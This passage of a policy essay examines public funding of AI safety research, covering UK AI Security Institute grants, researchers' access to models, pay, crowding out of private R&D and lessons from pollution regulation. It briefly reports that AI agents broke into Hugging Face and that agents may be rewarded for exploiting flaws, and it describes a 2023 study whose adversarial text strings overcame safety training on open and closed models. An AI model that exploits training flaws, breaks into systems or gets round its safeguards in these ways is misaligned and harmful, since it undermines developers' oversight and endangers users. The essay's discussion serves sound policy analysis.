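| Full access to a frontier model and its training | Change the model itself | The developer's own staff |

The UK AI Security Institute offers Alignment Project grantees cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. These credits usually provide the kind of access described in the first row of the table. The institute doesn't promise grantees the access that its own testers have. AI Forge also asks teams to estimate the model credits they need. If credits are their only access to commercial models, teams working on interpretability will probably have to study downloadable models, because ordinary paid use doesn't let them examine a model's internal workings.

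Downloadable models are a better substitute for closed frontier models than they used to be. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent ones performed about as well in hacking tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A university can therefore study a model that hacks about as well as the leading companies' models did half a year earlier, although the gap may be wider for other abilities.

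Faults in one model sometimes appear in others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used downloadable models to find strings of text that overcame safety training. The strings also worked on closed models, which the researchers could not see inside. They succeeded for about half of the harmful requests tried on GPT-4 but only about 2% of those tried on Claude 2. The researchers had found a serious fault without special access, but repairing it properly was harder. The companies they warned could block the published strings but not every other string the method might find.

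Outside researchers have more trouble finding substitutes for unreleased models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that no outsider could have downloaded or paid to use. A company may also cause a problem through how it trains its agents, for example by rewarding them after they exploit a flaw. Outside researchers can study the same kind of mistake in smaller models, but they can't tell whether a company is making it unless the company lets them see how it trains its agents.

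### Computing power, pay and staff

When the Alignment Project opened, Amazon Web Services offered it up to £5m in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that helps to fund it. If 60 projects shared the credits equally, each would get about £83,000. Anthropic spent about $61m a day on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to £5m in under three hours. At that rate, the $30m that Congress gave the National AI Research Resource for 2026 would cover about half a day.

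However, many safety experiments need very little computing power, as Anthropic's study of automated safety research showed. A university would struggle, though, to test whether a method still works after months of training on a frontier model, so someone with far more chips must run this last and most expensive test. Including developers among a programme's funders helps if it persuades them to run the test, but none of the programmes described here appears to require them to.

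AI companies' higher pay makes it hard for governments and universities to keep experts. In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 ($194,000) a year. The Institute for Progress budgets a similar average salary for technical employees at CAISI. Anthropic advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. The average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 would cover one researcher's salary for about three years at AISI's top rate, or two years at $300,000, with nothing left for other costs.

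Some experts accept lower pay because they want independence or influence on policy. Irving describes AISI as his favourite job and says he left to move back to California for family reasons. Resolution, which he helped to found, has a $160m grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. A public funder may therefore also have to compete with donors for senior staff. AI Forge narrows its choice of researchers further by allowing only American citizens and permanent residents to lead its projects and requiring other foreign researchers to get government approval to take part.

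### From call to result

Frontier models can change a lot while researchers wait for a decision on their grants.

| Programme | Start | Decision | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Early 2023 | First grants in October 2023 | Over several years |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Target of 8 to 10 weeks from application | Depends on the project |
| Alignment Project | July 30, 2025 | Planned for November 2025, announced February 20, 2026 | Depends on the project |
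| AI Forge | White House plan in July 2025 | No funded projects listed by late October 2026 | 12 months after each award |

The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its call to its announcement, although some applicants may have heard earlier. Downloadable models took about as long to catch up with the closed models in AISI's hacking tests. A one-year project would finish about 19 months after the call opened. An AI Forge team that won an award in December 2026 would finish in December 2027, almost two and a half years after the White House asked for the programme.

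Smaller grants can be quicker. The Challenge Fund gives up to £200,000 per project, and the timetable in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Grants* totals two to two and a half months, including about two weeks for applicants to improve their proposals. But both AISI funds normally pay monthly in arrears, so a small group must find money to start work before the first payment arrives.

Delay most harms research on the weaknesses of a single model, because the findings may be obsolete before the paper comes out. A theory of how incentives affect AI systems could stay useful for years. AI Forge plans to revise its list of challenges and invite new proposals about every six months. This should keep its questions current, but the answers won't come sooner unless it also awards grants faster. For urgent tests, a government institute that already has staff, chips and access to models is better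 than a grant competition.

### Depending on governments and companies

Public funding plans can change quickly. In February 2026 the government promised to open the Alignment Project's second round that summer. By mid-August AISI had said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It didn't give a reason. The government has since announced another £120m for AISI, but hasn't made clear how much will go to outside researchers.

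Ministers can also change what researchers work on. In 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, pressed the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to focus on defence and security, and said its long-term funding could be reviewed. According to The Independent, staff feared that the government would withdraw £100m, and the institute's chief executive later announced she was stepping down. AISI is even closer to government, as a directorate of the science and technology department. Its director since August 2026, Henry de Zoete, is a former government adviser who helped to set it up, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. That closeness helps AISI reach ministers but gives it little protection from a government with different priorities.

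Companies can withdraw their cooperation too. AISI tests unreleased models by agreement with developers, and it recently expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could delay AISI's access to its next model or provide a more limited version. AISI therefore has some reason to keep developers happy, even if its staff never consciously soften a result.

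A legal right of access would reduce this dependence. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and use independent experts to do so. That power is for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, not for giving university researchers models to experiment on. A government could go further and make developers provide secure access for approved research projects. Researchers would then no longer need a company's invitation, but security would be expensive and companies would have to trust outsiders with valuable secrets.

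### Measuring changed models

AISI's testing is the only one of these programmes with clear public evidence that developers changed their systems in response. Its staff, unlike those of the other programmes, see models early and report specific faults to people who can fix them. The grant programmes have mostly produced ideas and tools so far, and the newest have had little time to do even that. Their results don't yet prove that grants make frontier models safer, but it would be unfair to call them failures.

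Funders could collect better evidence without much extra money. They could ask developers which methods they tried, which they adopted and why they rejected the rest. A developer could keep the technical details confidential and still publish how many methods it tried and adopted. Government testers could compare a model with and without each method, and repeat the comparison on later models to see whether the benefit lasted.

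The 41 finalists that the Alignment Project turned down are also a useful comparison group for its grant winners. The comparison would be imperfect, because some of those finalists will have found money elsewhere and the winners were presumably stronger to begin with. But if developers were no more likely to try the winners' methods than the rejected finalists', AISI would have reason to spend less on grants and more on getting researchers access to models.

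## Does public money add to private safety research or replace it?

Public money can increase private safety spending or displace it, as the earlier example of four developers showed. Economists have tried since the 1950s to find out which is more common, mostly in industries such as energy, medicine and defence. Nobody appears to have measured the effect for AI safety.

### How a grant changes a company's plans

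*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) starts with a company that ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds every project that would earn more than the cost of capital. Suppose capital costs an AI developer 10% a year, a monitor for its AI agents would return 25%, and a study of deception would return 6%. The developer would fund the monitor anyway, so a grant for it would replace the developer's own spending. A grant for the study would add research, because the developer would not have funded it.

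Officials should therefore choose projects that companies would reject, but they may be tempted to choose ones that companies would pursue anyway. David and colleagues point out that agencies want to show successes, and that companies have the most reason to lobby for subsidies on projects that already promise them high profits.

Public money can also make a company's other projects more attractive. If a grant pays for equipment or for assembling a team, the next project costs less. Companies can use ideas from publicly funded research and hire the people it trained. A government contract may suggest that officials will later buy the finished product, and investors may treat an award as a sign of quality. But a company that didn't win an award may abandon a subject because it expects a subsidised rival to get there first.

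Private spending can fall without harming safety research. David and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which American semiconductor companies cut their own research when they joined a government-supported consortium, probably because they no longer had to repeat one another's work. Similarly, if four AI developers were each paying for the same test and a public institute supplied an equally good one, they could stop paying for their own and lose nothing.

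### Why the early studies disagreed

David and colleagues compared 33 sets of results. In 11 of them, public money replaced private research money on balance. This happened in 9 of the 19 studies of individual firms or parts of firms, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

The industry and national studies may overstate how much public money adds to private research spending. A scientific breakthrough can attract both companies and governments to the same industry, so their spending rises together even if neither affects the other. Studies of firms have a similar problem, since a company that is good at a subject tends to win government contracts for it and also to spend its own money on it.

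In 1957 David Blank and George Stigler compared 1,564 American manufacturers with and without government research contracts, and the answer depended on which firms they included. In firms with contracts, scientists doing private research made up a smaller share of the staff, which suggested that public money was replacing private research. When they left out firms that did no research, the effect almost disappeared, and among firms with more than 5,000 employees it reversed.

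Cutting public funding may also reduce private research by more than an equal increase would raise it. In a 1984 study, Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research managers at 25 firms about energy projects. An extra government dollar led the firms to add six cents of their own over two years. Losing a dollar led them to cut 25 cents in the first two years and another 19 cents in the third. If AI developers reacted the same way, a government that started a safety programme and then cancelled it could leave private research lower than before.

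### When the money goes into pay

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) gives another reason to doubt the optimistic results. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists grows only slowly when pay rises, so part of any increase in government spending raises salaries instead of buying more research. Goolsbee found this effect in American wage data, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that receive no public money must also pay the higher salaries, so they can afford fewer researchers.

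The following example uses invented figures. Private funders spend $400m a year on 1,000 safety researchers, or $400,000 each. The government adds $100m, and private spending stays fixed in dollars. The outcome depends on the elasticity of researcher supply, e, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. Total spending equals the number of researchers times their pay, so:

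researchers = (total spending)^(e / (1 + e))

Total spending rises to 1.25 times its old level. If e is 0.5, the exponent is one third and the number of researchers rises to about 1.08 times its old level. If e is 2, the exponent is two thirds and the number rises to about 1.16 times its old level.

| | Start | After, if e = 0.5 | After, if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 1,000 | 1,077 (up 8%) | 1,160 (up 16%) |
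| Pay | $400,000 | $464,000 (up 16%) | $431,000 (up 8%) |
| Researchers on private teams | 1,000 | 862 (down 14%) | 928 (down 7%) |
| Researchers on public money | 0 | 215 | 232 |

If e is 0.5, the government pays for 215 researchers but the field gains only 77, because the other 138 would have worked on private teams. If e is 2, the field gains 160. For a small programme, close to e / (1 + e) of the publicly paid researchers are additional, whatever the size of the field. That is a third when e is 0.5 and two thirds when e is 2.

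Private funders may raise pay to keep their teams from shrinking. If e is 0.5 and they keep all 1,000 researchers, pay rises by 39% and private spending by $157m, while the government's $100m hires about 180 people. Private teams don't grow, but someone who looked only at the accounts would think that each public dollar had attracted another $1.57 of private money.

David and colleagues think rising pay may partly explain why national studies so rarely find that public money replaces private research. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) describes a 2008 study of OECD countries, which found that subsidies increased research spending substantially but research employment by less. This could mean that researchers' average pay rose.

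### Just above and below the award line

Companies that win grants may already be stronger than those that don't, so comparing all winners with all losers can mislead. Economists can estimate the effect of the money more accurately by comparing applicants that only just won with applicants that only just lost.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared small firms that narrowly won research grants from the US Department of Energy with applicants that narrowly missed out. According to an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), three outside experts reviewed each application, and officials then ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. A separate office decided the number of awards. Competitions averaged about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. Firms just above the cutoff should therefore have resembled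 those just below it, apart from the grant.

A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. At that rate, 100 grants costing $15m in total would help about nine more firms get it. The grant also raised the chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. Young firms benefited most from the grants.

Howell thinks the grants worked because they paid for prototypes, which showed investors that the technology did what the firm claimed. Her results count against the alternative explanation that investors took the award as a sign of quality. If officials could recognise the best firms, those they ranked higher should have done better later, but rank did not predict later performance once she accounted for the award itself.

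Follow-up grants of $1m had no clear effect on venture capital. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that almost 40% of first-round winners didn't apply for a follow-up grant, and that a disproportionate number of these firms already had venture capital. Among larger firms that won many awards, the money seemed to replace private investment. An earlier study by Scott Wallsten, using 1980s data on the same kind of grant, found that private spending fell by a dollar for each dollar awarded.

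*Crowding in or Crowding Out?* reports a similar comparison for Czech business subsidies, using data from 2007 to 2021. In small and medium-sized firms, each unit of subsidy came with about 2.5 units of additional research spending.

These results suggest that a first grant to a young AI safety group could add a lot. The group might have no product to offer investors, but it could use the grant to get a result that persuades a donor to pay for the next stage. A frontier developer has more in common with the firms that won many awards, because it can already afford the research. Even when a grant helps a young group, the field as a whole may not gain, because the group's new donor might otherwise have supported someone else. Howell found no sign that winners harmed the losing applicants, but she didn't measure the effect on total energy investment.

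The same summary includes a warning about subsidies that let private investors choose the projects. American states offer tax credits to people who invest in start-ups. The credits raised the number of these investments by about 18%, but Howell and her co-authors found no increase in new high-tech firms or jobs. Investors often claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway, including some with relatives' companies. A tax credit for safety research would carry a similar risk.

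### Effects on a whole field

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) looked beyond the companies or researchers that receive grants. They studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where each institute funds applications in order of their scores until its money runs out. They grouped grants by disease, scientific method and year, and looked at applications close to the funding line. If a group had ten such applications, about five would be funded by chance, so a group with seven funded had received extra money by luck.

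They then compared company patents in areas that had received more or less NIH money than expected. They counted every patent on a related subject, including those that didn't draw on NIH research, so a fall in companies' other work would reduce the total. An extra $10m of NIH money still led to a net gain of 2.7 company patents. Half the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

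The study supports the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that NIH funding increased private patents. It is less direct evidence that the funding didn't displace private investment, because a company can patent more without spending more. AI developers may also react differently from drug companies. A published method for detecting deception might lead a developer to spend more on using it, or to cancel its own project on the same subject.

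Defence research provides another test, because governments often raise defence spending for reasons unrelated to scientific promise. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used predicted changes in defence research to estimate the effect of government money on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. A 10% rise in government-funded research increased privately funded research by 5% to 6%. If an industry had $100m of public money and $400m of private money, an extra $10m from the government would bring $20m to $24m from companies.

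AI safety grants may not have the same effect. A defence company may spend its own money because it hopes to sell the government an aircraft, and few AI safety grants lead to a purchase of that size. The increase is also measured in money, so some of it could be higher pay rather than more research.

### What the later reviews found

Recent studies are more favourable to public funding than the ones David and colleagues collected. Fornaro's review of studies from roughly the last 20 years concludes that public support increases private research spending. Business Finland, which gives companies such support, paid for the review. But Fornaro also reports similar findings from earlier reviews, including one from 2014 in which about 60% of studies found that public money added to private spending, and one from 2015 in which mainly older studies found that it replaced private spending.

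The size of the gain is less certain. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies published since 2000 and allowed for journals' tendency to favour striking results. They rejected the idea that subsidies replace private spending, but found no evidence that subsidies attract much more of it. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* notes that about 40% to 45% of the estimates in earlier reviews showed either no increase in private spending or a decrease. What Works Growth, which reviews evidence for local policymakers, found small positive effects in seven studies but calls the extent of crowding out an open question.

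Most of these studies concern subsidies to companies. *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D* also covers research that public bodies do themselves, as government AI institutes do, and finds that this work generally stimulates private research.

A government planning a safety programme could reasonably assume that, on average, private spending will stay about the same. A $100m programme would then add about $100m of spending, but less than that in research if it raised researchers' pay. The government would be unwise to count on companies spending much more in response, particularly soon. In a study of American drug companies that David and colleagues describe, private spending responded to public basic research only after six to eight years, far longer than an AI model stays current.

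### How scarce safety researchers are

According to David and colleagues, public money is more likely to add to private research when the public share of the field is small, the supply of researchers responds strongly to pay, the government uses grants more than contracts, and companies' returns fall only slowly as they do more research. AI safety probably meets the first condition, since Coefficient Giving's planned grants for 2026 far exceed AISI's budget. It is much less clear whether the supply of safety researchers responds strongly to pay.

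There is no official count of AI safety researchers, and apparently no published estimate of how their number responds to pay. Coefficient Giving says that staff, not money, now limit its work. O'Brien and colleagues also list a shortage of people with the necessary technical skills among the field's bottlenecks. Both suggest that higher pay would add few researchers in the short run. But the Alignment Project turned down 41 finalists, so at least some capable teams had ideas they lacked the money to pursue.

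Over several years, the supply of researchers should respond more strongly to funding in AI safety than in science as a whole, because the field is small and can recruit from the rest of machine learning. If the recruits come from teams that make models more capable, many supporters of safety research would welcome those teams losing staff. Experienced people who can lead a programme are harder to find, and more money can't quickly increase their number.

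If pay rises, developers, which already pay far more than AISI, can easily raise salaries further to keep their staff, but universities and non-profit groups often can't. In the invented example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose developers spend $300m of the $400m and non-profit groups spend the other $100m. If developers keep all their researchers and non-profit groups can't increase their spending, the non-profit groups lose about 23% of their staff. A public programme meant to support independent research could therefore weaken the independent groups it doesn't fund.

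Grant competitions also take researchers' time. Howell's interviews with start-ups and investors suggested that applying for one of the energy grants could occupy one or two employees for two months. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 or so applications took one researcher only two weeks, they took about 31 years of researchers' time in total. A short first-stage application reduces this waste.

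Governments can relieve the shortage of safety researchers by paying for training instead of projects. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer, 2001) criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking that universities would train enough of them. Training is slow, however, and supervisors have less time for their own research until their students finish.

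### Company gifts and public tests

Companies sometimes pay into government funds, as OpenAI did when it supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. The gift adds to total safety funding only if OpenAI would not otherwise have spent the money on its own safety team or another safety group. Outsiders can't tell, because companies don't publish a consistent record of their safety spending. A government that matches company gifts could ask for that record and match only the increase in spending. If a company normally gave £10m a year to outside safety research and now gave £12m, the government would match £2m.

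Moving research money from companies to a government fund could be useful even if the total stayed the same. Howell and her co-authors studied researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding, and found that companies replaced part of it. The researchers published less and were about twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, while their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved. Howell attributes this to companies using contracts to keep control of the results. When a company pays through a government fund instead, the fund can require publication.

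Public testing could let developers cut their own tests. If a developer spends $10m a year on testing and a government institute starts doing $4m worth of the same work, the developer could reduce its budget to $6m without changing the total amount of testing. But if the institute found faults the developer had missed, the developer might have to spend more on repairs, as OpenAI and Anthropic probably did after government testers broke through their safeguards in 2025. There appears to be no published evidence on which effect is larger.

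Governments can make public money less likely to replace private safety research by testing for dangers that companies can't assess well, such as those that require classified knowledge of weapons. They could also make developers finish and submit their own tests before government testing begins. That would need a legal duty, since government testing is now voluntary in Britain and the United States.

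### If AI does more of the research

AI agents that carry out safety experiments, like those in Anthropic's study, could make research less limited by the number of available staff. A funder could then buy more research by paying for computing power and model fees. Safety research uses a tiny share of the world's chips, so even a large public programme would barely affect their price.

Suppose that in the invented example, half of all spending goes to people and half to computing power, and the two contribute equally to the results. The government's money raises both budgets by 25%. If e is 0.5 and the price of computing power doesn't change, the field gets 25% more computing power but only 8% more people. The square root of 1.25 × 1.08 is about 1.16, so the field produces about 16% more research, twice the gain when research depends on people alone.

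The gain would be smaller if agents still needed experts to choose problems, build tests and catch cheating. Cheap agents might then make those experts more valuable and raise their pay further. Public money spent on model fees would also go to the developers.

### How a funder could find out

A safety funder could measure part of the effect in its next round of grants. Reviewers would score every application before they knew how many the funder could afford, as in the energy programme. The funder would then follow the teams on both sides of the cut-off for at least three years. It would record how much money each team raised elsewhere, whom it hired and from where, what it paid them, and what it published.

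If most of the teams that narrowly missed a grant did the same work with a donor's money, the grants mainly replaced private funding. If those teams dropped their projects while the winners attracted new donors, the grants added to private funding. Hiring records would show whether the winners took people from other safety teams or brought new people into the field.

One round of grants would be far too small to reliably detect a rise like the one Howell found, from 10% to 19%. Even a simple randomised trial would need about 240 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so public funders and donors would have to combine results from several rounds. When reviewers couldn't decide between two applications, the funder could also choose one by lot, which would make the comparison more reliable.

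This design can't detect an increase in pay across the field, because winners and losers hire from the same pool of people. Economists would have to compare whole subjects, as Azoulay and colleagues did. For example, if interpretability happened to receive more grants than expected and robustness fewer, they could compare changes in pay, staff numbers and company research in each. Developers would need to report how many safety researchers they employ as well as what they spend.

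## Research grants against rules in pollution control and energy

Extra research prevents harm only if companies use the results, and the studies of crowding in and crowding out measure spending and patents, not harm. Pollution control offers a better test because governments have funded research on cleaner technology for decades and have also taxed and limited emissions, and engineers can measure what comes out of a chimney.

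### Two market failures

*A tale of two market failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2005) argues that clean technology suffers from both of the problems described in the four-developer example. If a power company can pollute for free, it has little reason to buy equipment that cuts its emissions, so the equipment's inventor has few customers. Even if the inventor finds customers, rivals can copy the idea. Early buyers also help later buyers, who learn from their mistakes for free.

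Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, put this reasoning into a model of American electricity. In simplified form, a company in the model keeps paying for research until:

(1 − s) × R = a × V

One more unit of knowledge costs R and saves all producers a total of V. The company that does the research keeps a fraction a of V, and the government pays a fraction s of the cost. Society gains from more research until R equals V, and companies reach that point if s = 1 − a. If companies keep half the value of their research, the government should therefore pay half the cost.

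However, V includes only costs that producers would otherwise pay, so if pollution is free, V leaves out the harm that cleaner electricity prevents. Companies then do too little research even with the subsidy, and they still have no reason to burn less coal. A price on emissions corrects both problems, which is why economists recommend one instrument for each market failure.

A government could use a single instrument both to cut pollution and to encourage research, but it would have to overuse it. A pollution tax high enough to offset the way copying discourages research would also force companies to cut today's emissions by needlessly expensive means. A research subsidy large enough to replace the tax would have to make clean power cheaper than coal power whose producers pay nothing for the damage it causes.

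*Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* argues that taxes and tradable permits are likely to encourage cheaper innovation than detailed orders do. A company that pays for every ton it emits saves money whenever it finds a way to emit less, but it has little to gain from inventing a better device if it must install a particular one.

### Six policies for the same cut

Fischer and Newell estimated what six policies would each cost if used to cut carbon dioxide emissions from American electricity by 4.8%. In the first five years of their model, companies do research and learn from building renewable power. In the next 20 years, they use the cheaper technology that results. Companies keep half the value of their research. The costs below leave out the environmental benefit, which is the same for every policy.

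| Policy | Level needed | Cost relative to an emissions price | Rise in renewables research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on emissions | $7 per ton of carbon dioxide | 1.00 | 75% |
| Tradable limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | 765, then 743 tons per gigawatt-hour | 1.41 | 118% |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 0.83 cents per kilowatt-hour | 1.61 | 139% |
| Minimum share of renewable electricity | 6.0%, then 9.6% | 2.04 | 255% |
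| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2.47 | 277% |
| Subsidy for renewables research | 88% of research costs | 12.49 | 4,043% |

The research subsidy costs the economy $2.9bn a year, compared with $0.24bn for the emissions price. It reduces emissions by only 0.4% in the first five years, so nearly all of the cut has to come later. It also gives companies no reason to switch from coal to gas and customers no reason to use less electricity. Research must therefore make renewable power cheap enough to deliver the entire cut, and research spending has to rise more than fortyfold.

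When Fischer and Newell changed their assumptions, the research subsidy cost between 3.5 and 44 times as much as the emissions price. The subsidy did best when companies kept only a quarter of the value of their research, and worst when research did less to lower costs. But it was the most expensive of the six policies in every version they report.

The best result came from combining an emissions price with a 50% research subsidy and a small subsidy for learning through production. The price could then fall from $7 to $4.50 and still achieve the same cut in emissions. The combination left the economy $0.04bn a year better off, before counting the environmental benefit. Most of the cut came from the price, since a 50% research subsidy alone would have reduced emissions by only 1.4%.

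Fischer and Newell also conclude that a research subsidy by itself is not the next best choice for a government that can't get an emissions price through the legislature. This is relevant to the argument that governments should fund AI safety research because regulation is blocked. A less ambitious or less efficient rule might still do more than a grant programme if it gives developers some reason to act now.

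Fischer and Newell's model covers gradual improvements to existing technology over about 25 years. They think research subsidies probably matter more when the goal requires a breakthrough, and many researchers believe controlling very capable AI requires one.

### Research that nobody has to use

David Popp, in *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (2006), modelled the world economy over 350 years. His model includes research on energy efficiency and on a carbon-free energy source that initially costs more than four times as much as fossil fuel. The government can tax carbon, subsidise research or do both, and Popp calculated the best level of each.

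| Policy | Gain in welfare (1990 dollars) | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and research subsidies | $2.43 trillion | 100% |
| Carbon tax alone | $2.31 trillion | 95% |
| Research subsidies alone, allowing for environmental benefits | $0.27 trillion | 11% |
| Research subsidies alone, correcting only for spillovers | $0.23 trillion | 9% |

Subsidies that corrected only for spillovers raised research on the carbon-free source by 50% by 2105, far more than the tax did. But emissions hardly changed, because users still had no reason to give up fossil fuel. Users would likewise have no reason to adopt a method for monitoring AI agents that worked well but slowed the agents down.

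Popp also assumed that half of all new energy research would take scientists away from other valuable work. When he removed this assumption, research subsidies alone produced a larger gain than the tax alone. Subsidies also produced a much larger gain, $2.18 trillion, when he assumed that energy research had unusually large spillovers. The small gains from research subsidies in his main results therefore depend heavily on how scarce scientists are, which is also the main uncertainty in AI safety.

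### When a clean technology can take over

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) makes the most favourable case for research. In their model, scientists choose between improving clean machines and improving dirty ones. Each improvement builds on the last, and dirty machines start out more advanced. Without any policy, all scientists therefore work on dirty machines, the gap widens, and the environment eventually collapses.

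A research subsidy can shift scientists to work on clean machines. Once those machines are good enough, scientists will keep improving them without the subsidy because that work is more profitable. Whether this prevents an environmental disaster depends on how easily users can replace dirty products with clean ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when small price differences lead many users to switch.

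With the values Acemoglu and colleagues use, a temporary research subsidy can be enough by itself if the elasticity is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. Below 1.5, growth in the clean industry also makes the dirty industry grow, and the government has to intervene permanently.

The best policy combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax, even when the subsidy alone could prevent disaster. The tax reduces pollution now, and the subsidy changes what scientists work on. A government that has only the tax must use it for both purposes. In one example, with an elasticity of 10, the tax has to start 40 times higher than it would alongside a subsidy.

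Delay is harmful because dirty technology keeps improving while the government waits. With the same high elasticity and a very low discount rate, putting off the best policy for ten years is as harmful as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

The disagreement with the other two models is mainly about whether clean technology can beat dirty technology on price or quality. In Popp's model, carbon-free energy starts out too expensive for research to make it competitive soon. When he cut its starting price by two thirds, it supplied 64% of the world's energy by 2105 with no climate policy. A government can rely more on research if it expects a safe technology to become cheaper or better than the unsafe one, but it needs a rule if it expects safety always to cost extra.

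These are all simulations, and Bosetti et al. (2011) noted in *What should we expect from innovation* that there was still little quantitative evidence on how innovation policy should fit into climate policy. The evidence that invention follows incentives is stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study showing that American air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), a review of later work, reports ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

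### Sulphur dioxide scrubbers

In several papers, including *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005), Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell studied how research funding and rules affected equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from the exhaust of coal-fired power stations. The usual device, a scrubber, sprays the gas with a mixture of water and lime or limestone, which reacts with the sulphur dioxide and removes it as a solid.

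A few British power stations were already using scrubbers in the 1930s. In the United States, public bodies were studying sulphur removal by the 1950s, and a 1955 law set up a federal research programme on air pollution. But inventors took out only a handful of American patents on the subject each year, and power companies bought almost no equipment.

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1971 limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel. Plants could meet this limit with scrubbers or low-sulphur coal. A stricter rule in 1979 also required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur, depending on the coal, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. Patenting rose sharply around the time of the 1970 Act, starting shortly before it passed, and stayed far above its earlier level.

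The details of the rules also influenced what people invented. Cleaning coal before burning it had attracted many inventors in the 1970s, but it couldn't remove enough sulphur to satisfy the 1979 rule, and patenting on it declined.

Early scrubbers clogged and corroded, and their costs rose at first. As power companies installed more of them, engineers learned to make them simpler and more reliable. The cost of building one for a standard plant roughly halved between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, and the best new systems came to remove at least 95% of the sulphur. Rubin and his co-authors later estimated that building costs fell by about 11% each time total installed capacity doubled, a rate at which costs halve after about six doublings.

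Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell concluded that regulation, and the expectation of it, did more for invention than public research funding alone. They didn't dismiss the funding, and they also credited the government for conferences where engineers from rival companies exchanged results.

Other explanations fit part of the record. The earlier research may have supplied the knowledge that companies patented once they had customers. If so, the rules got credit for work that grants had begun. Public research also continued after the rules arrived. In the 1970s the EPA paid for large tests at the Shawnee power station in Kentucky, where engineers learned how to stop limestone scrubbers from clogging. Patents are also a biased measure, because companies patent what they hope to sell, while a public laboratory may publish its results without patenting them.

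General technical progress is a less convincing explanation for the increases. In *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies* (2006), Popp compared the United States, Japan and Germany and found that inventors responded to rules in their own country but not to rules abroad. If general progress had caused the increases, we wouldn't expect their timing to follow each country's laws.

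Popp's earlier study, *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), shows that until 1990 inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, since a plant gained nothing by exceeding the required percentage. The 1990 law let plants trade permits to pollute, and new inventions then removed more sulphur. An AI law that required a fixed score on a safety test could likewise give developers no reason to exceed it.

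The scrubber record supports the theory that research achieves little without demand. It is weaker evidence that rules could have succeeded without the research, because nobody observed rules operating without it.

### Requirements ahead of the technology

Scrubbers existed before the law effectively required them. Technology forcing, in which the law requires something companies can't yet do, has a more mixed record.

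The best-known success is the catalytic converter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount a year later. Carmakers said they couldn't do it in time. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, but the EPA and Congress repeatedly postponed the final limits, which took effect for hydrocarbons in 1980 and carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit, and new cars didn't have to meet the original figure until the mid-1990s.

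The carmakers were partly right about the deadline, but the requirement still led to a technology that greatly reduced pollution. Carmakers also had help from specialised suppliers, which wanted to sell catalysts and had no reason to call the task impossible. AI has fewer such suppliers. A company that sells monitoring software can show what monitoring is feasible, but only a few firms can do the same for training frontier models.

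A 2007 American law required 100m gallons of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from materials such as straw and wood, in 2010 and 500m in 2012. The industry couldn't make nearly that much, and producers registered only about 20,000 gallons in 2012. The EPA had already cut that year's target to under 11m gallons, and a court rejected even that figure as unrealistic. The programme also had research support, since the Energy Department had offered up to $385m towards six plants in 2007. Combining research funding with a rule doesn't guarantee success if the technology is further away than legislators think.

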